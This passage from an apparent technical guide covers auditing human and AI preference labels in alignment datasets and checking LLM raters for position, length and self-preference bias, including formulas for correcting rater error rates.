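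False statements are harder to catch. In one HelpSteer2 record, a user asks for articles about road-reporting systems for a student project. The response lists five titles, credits them to professional and government bodies, and has the highest possible helpfulness score, 4. Song and colleagues could not verify the sources. At least three people rated each HelpSteer2 response, so presumably several of them accepted the list without checking it. Song and colleagues suggest that raters favour fluent, well-formatted answers even when the content is invented.

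The same record and another in HelpSteer2 have opposite labels on similar prompts. In the second, a user asks for literature on an app for reporting road problems, again for a student project. The response, which has a score of 1, cites unnamed studies in which such an app raised compliance with traffic laws by 70% and cut accidents by 30%. The response in the first record also offers evidence that nobody can trace, but it didn't lose points for it.

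To find such pairs, a program converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then retrieves the nearest prompts and compares their labels. A person still has to read the results, because similar prompts can deserve different labels. Here the second prompt is a longer conversation with several requests. Song and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the arbitrator, the model that gives a second verdict on a suspect label. Its verdict against the first response rests partly on the list crediting organisations instead of authors. This is weak evidence, because organisations publish reports under their own names. The failed search for the sources is much stronger evidence.

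### Six sources of unreliable feedback

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, looked for the causes of bad labels in HH-RLHF. They began by scoring both responses in every pair with eight reward models that did well on RewardBench, then counted how many models' scores agreed with the human label.

| Models that agree with the label | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs | All pairs |
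|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.02% | 6.78% | 7.11% |
| 1 to 3 | 30.94% | 14.23% | 18.66% |
| 4 to 7 | 38.74% | 36.59% | 37.16% |
| All 8 | 22.29% | 42.40% | 37.07% |

Most of the committee disagrees with the label in about 26% of pairs. Yeh and colleagues argue that outside models are less likely to have learned the dataset's errors than models trained on it. But according to their appendix, at least four of the eight committee models had HH-RLHF in their training data, which probably made them more likely to agree with its labels, including the wrong ones. Because the models' training data overlaps, their eight votes are also weaker evidence than eight independent opinions.

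The researchers then drew 40 records from each of the four groups, half from each task, and had three annotators read every one, for 480 annotations in all. Annotators judged whether the chosen response was better, the rejected one was better, both were good or both were bad, and explained each answer. Their agreement ranged from fair to moderate on Fleiss's kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters.

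Yeh and colleagues used the records and explanations to identify six sources of unreliable feedback. They calculated how common each source was in three sets of problem records: those where the whole committee and a majority of annotators opposed the label, those where a majority of annotators found both responses bad, and those where the annotators disagreed with one another.

| Source | Committee and majority oppose the label | Both responses bad | Annotators disagree |
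|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeling by people | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both responses | 9% | 36% | 4% |

In a typical mislabeled example, a user likes the idea of board games for a date and asks for other suggestions. The chosen response praises board games without naming any, while the rejected one proposes dancing, a hike or cooking together.

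The researchers drew only 40 records from the group in which all eight models opposed the human label, and the 64% is a share of the cases they examined. The percentages in the column fit 33 cases, of which 21 were mislabeled. Careful readers therefore found a clear human mistake in about half of the 40 records. Unanimous opposition from the models is a good reason to reread a record, but it does not settle which response is better.

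Annotators often apply different criteria when one response answers immediately and the other asks questions first. For example, when a user asks how to get laundry cleaner, one response gives general advice and the other asks about the stains, the water temperature and the fabric softener. Which is more helpful depends on whether the annotator values speed or a precise answer. Annotators can also look for the same quality but have different thresholds for how much of it is enough. When a user asks when Black Friday sales start, one response is that it depends on the business and the other is that they rarely start before November. Some annotators rated both responses as good, while others rated both as bad.

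The last two sources produce pairs in which both responses fail. In one pair, a user planning to burgle a neighbour's house asks whether to go late at night. The chosen response discusses the timing and advises against stealing laptops, while the rejected one tells the user to be very quiet. Neither response discourages the burglary itself, so no label could be right, but the HH-RLHF crowdworkers had to pick one. Such pairs were especially common in the harmlessness data where the committee was split. This may partly explain the split, since a reward model cannot reject both responses.

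Some of Yeh and colleagues' own classifications are debatable. In one conversation, the assistant describes a horror film about a family trying to escape a snowbound cabin where a murder-suicide once took place, and the user asks for the title. The chosen response names *Cabin in the Woods* and the rejected one names *The Shining*. They list this under highly subjective questions and say the better response depends on which film the user prefers. But the question was factual, and the label seems inverted. The plot resembles *The Shining*, although that film is set in a hotel, while *The Cabin in the Woods* is about a group of students.

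### Separating error from disagreement

Of the six sources, only mislabeling is clearly an error by the dataset's own criterion. Subjective questions, different criteria and different thresholds usually lead to disagreement. When both responses are bad, flipping the label would not help because the problem is the pair itself.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) draws a similar distinction for safety labels, using disagreements between language models that annotated BeaverTails, an open safety dataset. Some disagreements arise because an annotator marks a safe response as unsafe when only the prompt is unsafe. This is an error, because the instructions are to judge the response. Others arise because the policy is unclear, for instance when a response withholds a dangerous answer but explains how to search for it. The rest reflect different values, such as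 opposing views on whether factual information about sex is safe. Relabeling fixes the errors, but an unclear policy needs a clearer rule, and more careful annotation won't resolve differences in values.

If each response also has its own grade, a program can separate some label errors from disagreements between annotators. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the grades good, normal and bad. If the chosen response is normal and the rejected one is good, the grades contradict the preference, so the pair contains an error. If one annotator grades the pair good and normal and another grades it good and bad, they disagree only about the size of the gap, and the label stands. This test finds contradictions within a record but doesn't show whether the grades or the preference is wrong.

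Song and colleagues instruct the arbitrator to distinguish label errors from valid disagreement. On HelpSteer2, the arbitrator receives two similar records with very different scores and decides whether one annotator was wrong, both were wrong, the annotators validly disagreed, or the records are unrelated. On HH-RLHF, it must leave a label unchanged if both responses are poor or neither is clearly better.

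Labels can contradict each other without anyone making a mistake. If they prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can satisfy all three preferences, so a Bradley–Terry model can't fit them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes such cycles to near ties between responses that differ mainly in style, to subjective tasks, and to groups of annotators with different preferences.

Near ties appear to be common. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, used the reward model FsfairX to score five open DPO datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the model scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The researchers suspect that some of the labels in the remaining pairs were arbitrary choices between almost identical responses. Agreement was higher in the fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, but it too contains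 pairs of programs that do exactly the same thing, where the chosen one only adds comments. Such a pair is a tie if the criterion is correctness, though the label may be right if the criterion is readability.

Many of FsfairX's disagreements with the labels could be its own mistakes, so the share of labels it disagrees with isn't an error rate. Yeh and colleagues, who also used the model on their committee, report in their appendix that it scores 83.6% on RewardBench overall but only 65.1% on the hard chat questions.

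### The same 720 records, labeled in different ways

Annotators may disagree about a record because the record is ambiguous, because of the question they had to answer, or because of which annotators were chosen. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tried to separate these explanations by having the same 720 HH-RLHF records labeled several times. Half of the records came from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data.

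The human annotators were 33 people on a graduate computer science course. In one task, they rated each response on its own from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, picked the better one or neither, and said whether their pick was a little or much better. Two people annotated each record, and each did the two tasks at different times. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

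| Measure | Single ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on the scores | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Two annotators make the same choice (A, B or neither) | 54% | 59% |
| Weighted kappa on that choice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Scores at least three points apart | 9.8% | 13% |

When annotators rated each response separately, the researchers derived the choice by comparing the two scores. Neither separate ratings nor direct comparisons produced clearly better agreement. This is compatible with NVIDIA's finding that pairs derived from ratings made poor training data, because annotators can agree equally well on labels that are not equally useful for training.

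Annotators' labels also differed between the tasks. The same person, judging the same two responses, made the same choice in both only 60% of the time. The records annotators disagreed on differed too. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a record ambiguous if its scores were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the two tasks' sets of ambiguous records was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that very few records are "universally ambiguous" and that the two tasks may measure different things.

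The first conclusion is reasonable, but some records do seem to cause trouble in either task, since two unrelated sets of these sizes would overlap by only about 0.11. The second is less secure because nobody repeated the same task, and people are inconsistent even when the format stays the same. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at pairs of similar prompts scored by the same person and counted scores at least 15 points apart as conflicting. The median annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of these pairs in PRISM, a dataset of human preference scores, and on about a third in a second dataset, PluriHarms. Some similar prompts deserve different scores, but the figures suggest that part of the 40% change between tasks would have occurred even if the task had stayed the same.

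Dsouza and Kovatchev then replaced the people with language models of up to eight billion parameters. One method used perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model, and counted the response with lower perplexity as the preferred one. Pairs of models agreed strongly, with a weighted kappa above 0.8 for all but one pair, which reached 0.75. This isn't surprising, because most of the pairs consisted of a model and its own instruction-tuned version. In the other method, they asked the models directly. Three of the four models tested this way had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.25 with the human labels, and the smallest had none.

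With the perplexity method, the records that models disagreed on were hardly ever the ones that people disagreed on, with an overlap below 0.07. An auditor who used disagreement between such models to find records that are hard for people would therefore mostly pick the wrong records. Agreement with people rose with model size under this method, so little can be inferred from the low figures about the much larger models that auditors now use as raters. The figures do show that strong agreement between two models is poor evidence that a label matches human judgment.

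### One label for helpfulness and safety

A single label can hide a conflict between criteria even if every rater follows the instructions. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, a manual and automated audit of HH-RLHF, reports "conceptualization failures" as well as gaps in coverage and poor-quality data. *Helpful or Safe?* asks whether UltraFeedback's binarized label reflects general quality or one particular way of trading helpfulness against safety.

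The researchers drew 500 pairs at random and scored both responses with three reward models, to see how often each model prefers the response that UltraFeedback labels as chosen:

| Scorer | Agreement with UltraFeedback's label |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a general scorer trained without UltraFeedback | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B, a general scorer, with its default weights | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B's safety score, trained on BeaverTails | 45.2% |

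The safety score falls below the 50% expected from guessing by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.033), so it slightly favours the rejected responses. The researchers consider this consistent with labels that encode a particular tradeoff between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal standard of quality.

The last two rows come from the same model, so the contrast between them mainly reflects what the model was scoring for. This also means the study has two independent scorers rather than three. The labels are certainly closer to general helpfulness than to this safety score. But they still agree with the safety score on 226 of 500 pairs (45.2%), only 24 fewer than an even split. If UltraFeedback had systematically rewarded unsafe responses, agreement should be much lower.

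The sample may also explain the result. The 500 pairs were chosen at random, and most of UltraFeedback's prompts come from general instruction and chat collections. If both responses to a request for a summary are harmless, a safety score has little to measure and may reflect something irrelevant, such as length. Safety labels are also uncertain. *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that BeaverTails' annotators agreed on whether a response was safe only 81.68% of the time. A more direct test would use only pairs in which one response is more helpful and the other clearly safer, and count how often UltraFeedback prefers each.

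Even in those pairs, a label that favours the more helpful response wouldn't be an error by UltraFeedback's criterion, because safety was not among the four aspects GPT-4 rated. A developer who needs a cautious model would have to add a safety rating, since the existing labels wouldn't measure safety even if they were corrected.

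## Setting up an LLM rater and checking it against people

Human readers would take far too long to add a safety rating to all of UltraFeedback, or a second opinion to every pair, so an auditor can give most of this work to an LLM rater. A rater consists of a model, a prompt and a script that parses the output, and a fault in any of the three can produce wrong verdicts.

### Writing the prompt

A rater can score one response or compare two. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 models on responses to 5,000 prompts from the Tülu preference data. Single scores for the same response changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale, because most responses look good in isolation. If both responses in a pair get 9 out of 10, the scores can't be used to check the label. In a comparison, the rater considers the difference between the responses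 directly and gives a preference, which can be checked against the label. But if the criterion is correctness, the rater should judge each response separately, since both may be wrong and a comparison would still favor one.

*TrustJudge* (2025) gives a typical comparison prompt. The rater must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and finish with [A], [B], or [C] for a tie. An auditor should replace that list of qualities with the dataset's own criterion. Otherwise, a rater that rewards creativity will report "errors" in a dataset whose annotators judged only correctness. The prompt also requires the rater to ignore length while rewarding detail, and these two instructions are in tension.

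A checklist is often better than a list of qualities. Dietz, of the University of New Hampshire, describes raters that check a response for specific facts, constraints or errors instead of giving it one overall score. For the text-scrambling program from HelpSteer3, the checklist would cover the reversed words, the reversed letters, the inserted first letter and the 20-word limit. When the rater's verdict differs from the label, the auditor can see which item caused the difference.

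The explanation should normally come before the verdict, because a language model writes from left to right and an explanation that follows the verdict can't influence it. The order matters less if the model reasons before its visible answer or if the task is simple. *MSQA* (2026) has Gemini 3.1 Pro compare a short answer with a known correct one and put a 0 or 1 on the first line. Its prompt also states that extra information doesn't make an answer wrong, so raters don't have to guess that rule.

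The rater also needs the option of a tie. Pairs of near-identical responses are common in preference data, and a rater that has to pick one will contradict about half of those labels by chance.

### When swapping the order reverses the verdict

Raters tend to favour a response for its position, so each pair should go through the rater twice, once in each order. Take the laundry question from HH-RLHF, where one response gives advice and the other asks questions first. These verdicts are invented:

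| Run | Shown as A | Shown as B | Output | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advice | Questions | [A] | Advice |
| 2 | Questions | Advice | [A] | Questions |

The rater chose whichever response came first, so it gave the same letter when the order was swapped. A script that compares only the letters would count this as agreement. The script needs to convert each letter back to the response it stood for first.

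*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) counts a reversal like this as a tie. That works for a final score, but the log should record it separately, for example as "order-dependent", to distinguish a verdict determined by the order from one where the rater rated the two answers equal by outputting [C] both times.

For each run, the log should hold the record's identifier, the exact versions of the model and the prompt, the order, the raw output, the verdict that the script extracted, and whether the extraction failed. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had two raters debate each verdict, and accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points between the first round and the last. But their script had entered "A" whenever it couldn't read a first verdict, and they hadn't kept the raw outputs. They concede that, as a result, nobody can tell how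 much of the gain came from the debate.

### How well current raters do

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as raters on three public tests, RewardBench, MT-Bench and JudgeBench, in March and April 2026. MT-Bench contains experts' preferences between chat answers, and JudgeBench contains hard questions with objectively correct labels. The table shows six of the models, and its last three columns give Cohen's kappa between the rater and the test's labels.

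| Rater | Released | Position bias | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.004 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.038 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.083 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 0.094 | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.826 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 0.125 | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.817 |
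| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 0.192 | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |

The raters perform similarly on MT-Bench but very differently on JudgeBench, so a good result on chat preferences is weak evidence that a rater will do well on questions with a right answer. Some raters may be better than their scores in the table, because Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

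The MT-Bench kappas look low beside the raw agreement. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the kappa is 0.511 and the raw agreement is 84.9%. Ties are a more likely cause of the gap than chance agreement, which is the explanation Norman and colleagues give. The 84.9% leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. If chance agreement were about one third, as Norman and colleagues say, the kappa would be (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or 0.77. An agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were handled.

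Raters are good at checking whether a response follows instructions. On LLMBar, a set of 419 response pairs designed to mislead raters about this, the best rater that Yang and colleagues tested was right 90.0% of the time. Results on style are more mixed. On Chatbot Arena, users pick the answer they prefer, and style strongly influences their choice. The best rater matched 74.2% of 1,997 votes from the site, though some of the disagreement must come from differences in users' tastes. Raters are also fairly good at catching overt faults. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that raters spot violent content more reliably than unsafe financial advice.

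LLM raters do best when they can compare each answer with a reference, an answer known to be correct. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 judged 4,530 answers about solar cells with the reference provided, and 99.4% of its verdicts were right.

### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias in the table is how far the rater's rate of picking the first response is from 50% when every pair is shown in both orders. Qwen 3 8B's 0.192 means that it picks one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 picks each position almost equally often.

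Reversals towards A and towards B can cancel out, so a rater can have a bias near zero even when the order affects its verdicts. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted reversals, and found that the median rater reversed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found a reversal rate of 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7, a 2026 model, and 32.0% for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B. Position bias is smaller in stronger models, but still large enough to justify the second run.

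Rerunning the same prompt in the same order won't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias of the 21 raters, yet its verdicts agreed almost perfectly across repeated runs (0.992). Stable verdicts can also differ from human ones. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites two small raters whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with a human panel's.

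The evidence on length bias is less consistent. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of at most about 0.01 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 raters. Yang and colleagues padded responses with a harmless stock phrase and measured a length bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Padding is the more direct test because it changes only the length. In ordinary pairs, the longer response may also be better or worse, which can hide a bias. Norman and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that the bias has gone.

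An auditor can test a rater for position and length bias without human labels. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) starts from a good response and degrades it, so the right verdict is known in advance. If the rater prefers the degraded copy when it comes first or is longer, the error is due to position or length bias.

Self-preference is a rater's tendency to favour its own output. Krumdick and colleagues measured it as two error rates. On average, raters passed more wrong responses when they had written the responses themselves, and the gap was largest when they had no reference answer or used their own answer as the reference. Those raters date from 2024, so the figures can't be applied to newer ones. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses a simple method to measure the bias in current raters. Three raters from different companies grade the same answers, and a rater counts as lenient when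 it passes an answer that the other two fail. A rater that is more lenient towards answers from its own company's models than towards other answers probably has a self-preference.

Choosing a rater from a different company reduces the risk but may not remove it. Later work cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* links the preference to how familiar the text is to the rater. Many open models were trained on the outputs of a few large ones, so their writing may be familiar to a rater from another company.

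### Using several raters

If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. In practice, raters tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues sampled one model several times and estimated the correlation between its errors at 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and at least 0.94 for Qwen3. By their formula, a correlation of 0.7 would reduce the accuracy of the three-rater majority from 90% to 80.5%. Five votes from Qwen3-1.7B raised its accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 48.2%.

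Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median verdict of three LLM raters and found that it never beat the best single rater and was significantly worse on HelpSteer2. The comparison favors the single rater, because the researchers identified the best one on the same data. But the raters did share errors. On 92 medical items that another grading model had got wrong, 55.8% of their verdicts matched its wrong answer, compared with 27.5% expected if errors were independent. However, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small raters from different model families agreed with people more closely than one large rater did.

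A panel of LLM raters can still help if a few votes against an output are enough to fail it. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports on LLM raters that passed over 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. Majority voting helped only marginally, so AICET proposes this rule, which it calls a "minority veto". The veto suits an audit that sends failed records to a person, because a false alarm only adds some reading, while a missed error stays in the dataset.

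### When the rater doesn't know the answer

A rater without a reference answer has to work out the correct answer itself. Krumdick and colleagues tested how much this matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, which gave 1,200 responses. Three people labeled each response as correct, incorrect or not sure, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear majority.

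Five of the six models then served as raters. For each question, the researchers knew from the human labels whether the rater had answered it correctly itself. The table gives the kappa with the human labels when the rater judged one response at a time:

| Rater | Its own answer was | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
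| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, agreement is poor on the questions that the rater itself answered wrong. A human reference brings agreement back up, to 0.81 for GPT-4o, so agreement was poor because the rater didn't know the answer, not because these questions are hard for any grader. Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference also does better than the much larger GPT-4o without one.

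The same thing happened with 2026 models. Han and colleagues used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a type of device. A program computed the reference answers from 45,441 device records. Six systems answered every question, but only 20.4% of their answers were correct.

| Rater | Reference | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
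| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.982 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.621 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.112 |

Both small models with the reference beat Opus 5.5 without it. Giving Opus up to eight relevant passages from the literature hardly helped (0.576), because a rater can't confirm a median over hundreds of devices from eight passages. These questions are an extreme case, since many of them can't be answered without the database. On general questions, a strong rater will know far more of the answers.

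Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested raters in three languages and found that they tended to pass wrong answers when they had no reference answer. Adding one changed up to 85% of the verdicts, depending on the setting, and the changes generally agreed with a sample of human labels. Raters aren't always too generous, though. Without a reference, Opus 5.5 rejected nearly a third of the correct solar-cell answers and accepted only a ninth of the wrong ones.

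A bad reference can be worse than none. In an experiment on questions that GPT-4o could answer, Krumdick and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a reference they had edited to contain an error. They also checked 40 of the GPT-4 reference answers that come with MT-Bench, and 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. People can confirm a model's answers instead of writing every reference themselves. In the experiment, GPT-4o's answers gave a kappa of 0.61 once people had confirmed them, compared with 0.69 for human-written references.

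References also suit only some prompts. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving a rater a reference raised its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers, from 0.645 to 0.919 on 500 pairs. When the task was to find errors in summaries, the reference led the rater to mark correct sentences as errors, although this effect was small and may be partly noise. Summaries and most responses in a general preference dataset can be good without resembling a reference, so a checklist is safer for them.

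### When checking is easier than answering

Developers use LLM raters partly because they expect checking an answer to be easier than writing one. Whether it is easier depends on the task. Lambert argues that checking is easier for preference data in general, but Krumdick and colleagues' results seem to contradict this.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes computational, factual and aesthetic versions of the argument that checking an answer is easier than producing one. The computational version is the strongest. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, however long it took to solve, and a poem in which every sentence must start with g is also easy to check. But for many problems, checking is as hard as answering. To check the median efficiency of a thousand devices, for example, the rater has to calculate it again.

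For facts, a model's advantage in recognising correct answers over stating them depends on how much has been written about the subject. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a correct fact before they could state it. Tests of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers showed a similar pattern. When very little had been written about a subject, the models could neither recognise nor state the fact. With somewhat more, they could recognise it, and with plenty they could do both. A rater can therefore be useful on facts that it can recognise but not state. This fits the low but mostly positive kappas for questions that the raters got wrong.

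When the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new ones. A rater may similarly pass an outdated response. Wrong answers are also harder to reject when they are plausible. For example, it is harder to reject "London" as the capital of France than "Banana". The wrong responses in alignment data tend to be plausible because most of them come from language models.

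The aesthetic version is plausible, since models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own, but it is hard to test because there is no objective measure of the result.

Even where checking an answer is easier than producing one, the advantage applies to judging one response at a time, not to listing every acceptable answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models a list of words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) rose with model size, from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging single words and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing all the words that fit. These models answered without step-by-step reasoning. With it, the gap almost disappeared for GPT-5.1. When reviewing lists, models also noticed a wrongly included item six to seven times as often as a missing one. An auditor who has a model write the list of acceptable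 answers should therefore test the list on responses already known to be correct. The sections on mathematics and code cover further problems with proofs and programs.

### Testing the rater on a human-labeled sample

Some faults in an LLM rater show up before anyone labels any data. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, gives its raters three control answers for each case: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A rater that doesn't score the reference solution far above the other two isn't ready for use.

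For the main test, people label a random sample from each source of prompts, with references and without seeing the LLM rater's verdicts. It helps to keep each person's label as well as the majority, because disagreeing with the majority is hardly an error when people were split or unsure. For example, the open *No Free Labels* data on Hugging Face has a separate row for each judgment, and one response about pension plans got one "Correct" and two "Not sure".

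The auditor then counts the four possible outcomes. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives them for a rater that graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Rater: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Rater: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

Overall agreement is 88.3%. The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the rater passes, is 0.9 / (0.9 + 27.1) = 3.2%. The false rejection rate, the share of correct answers that it fails, is 10.8 / (61.2 + 10.8) = 15.0%. This rater is strict and often failed answers that were correct but not specific enough. For preference pairs, false acceptance means agreeing with a wrong label, and false rejection means disagreeing with a correct one.

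A rater can have high overall agreement with people and still be useless. If 5% of answers are wrong, a rater that passes 96% of the correct ones but catches only 25% of the wrong ones agrees with people 92% of the time, more often than the legal rater did. The average score can also mislead. When given the literature passages, Opus 5.5 marked 20.8% of the solar-cell answers as correct, almost exactly the true 20.4%. But it had rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones, and the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

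The false acceptance rate depends only on the wrong answers in the sample, and there may be few of them. If a random sample of 200 records contains 10 wrong answers and the rater catches all 10, its false acceptance rate could still be as high as 26%. The auditor needs to add more wrong answers, for instance by taking them from the log of faults found by reading or by introducing errors into good answers.

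Once both rates are known, a formula can correct the rater's total. If the rater passes a share $r$ of the answers, the true share of correct answers is

$$b = \frac{r - \text{FA}}{1 - \text{FA} - \text{FR}}$$

where FA and FR are the false acceptance and false rejection rates. For the legal rater this gives (0.621 − 0.032) / (1 − 0.032 − 0.150), or 72%, which matches the human labels, as it must on the sample that supplied the rates.

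The correction fails if the rater's error rates differ elsewhere in the data. One of the six solar-cell systems could query the database directly, and 52.6% of its answers were right. Without a reference, Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers, probably because they looked precise, and estimated the system's accuracy at 66.4%. Correcting that estimate with Opus's average error rates gives 95%, which is much further from the true 52.6%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows error rates to vary between parts of the data, and an auditor should at least calculate them separately for each source.

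### How many human labels a rater can save

A safer correction uses the human labels directly. Suppose a rater checks 10,000 preference labels and upholds 88% of them. People check another 400 and uphold 95%, while the rater upholds 87% of those same 400. The rater is eight points too strict on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the dataset is 96%. In symbols, with $\tilde{s}$ for the rater's verdict and $s$ for the human one (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

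$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

The first sum covers the $N$ records that only the rater has judged, and the second covers the $n$ that people have judged too. If both samples are random, the estimate is right on average however biased the rater is. But the second term is uncertain when $n$ is small, and more verdicts from the rater don't reduce that uncertainty.

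*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows how many human labels the best version of this method can save. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the rater's verdicts and the human ones, each human label counts for at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels used without the rater, even with unlimited verdicts from the rater. The paper's main theorem is that if the rater's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the share of answers that are correct, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so the rater saves at most half of the human labels.

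For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a rater's verdicts are right 90% of the time. A rater that passes every answer would also be right 90% of the time but would provide no information. In the best case, the rater catches all 100 wrong answers and wrongly rejects 100 correct ones. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44 and each human label is as informative as 1.8 labels used alone, so a job that needs 1,000 human labels without the rater needs 556 with it.

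Dorner and colleagues were writing about evaluating new models, which are often better than the model that rates them. Their result doesn't depend on how the verdicts are produced, so it applies equally to an audit of labels. If 95% of a dataset's labels are right and the rater's verdicts on them are right 90% of the time, the condition holds and the rater saves at most half the human labels. A rater therefore helps least in estimating the error rate when the dataset is good. It can still be very useful for finding individual records to reread, which the theorem doesn't cover.

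A rater can exceed the limit if it is more accurate than the answers or labels it checks, and giving it a reference is the most reliable way to achieve that. By the same formula, Opus 5.5's error rates on the solar-cell answers would make each human label worth up to about 30 human labels with the reference, but only about 1.5 without it. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MT-Bench and the multiple-choice test MMLU, saving more than half of the human labels was rare and happened only when a leading model rated much weaker ones.

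## Rating mathematics

Many mathematics datasets supply a reference answer for every problem. These answers are most useful when only one answer can be right. Matching a solution's final answer to the reference shows whether that answer is correct, but an auditor may also want to know whether the reasoning holds. That requires checking each step. Grading a whole proof means deciding whether the argument fully establishes the claim, and many proofs have no final answer to match. Raters are much better at matching answers than at checking steps or grading proofs, so an auditor has to know which of these tasks produced the dataset's labels.

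### Matching the final answer

A program can do most of the matching. A typical symbolic answer checker works like this:

1. It finds the final answer, usually by looking for a box that the prompt told the model to put it in.
2. It strips out spaces and formatting, and accepts the answer if the remaining text is identical to the reference.
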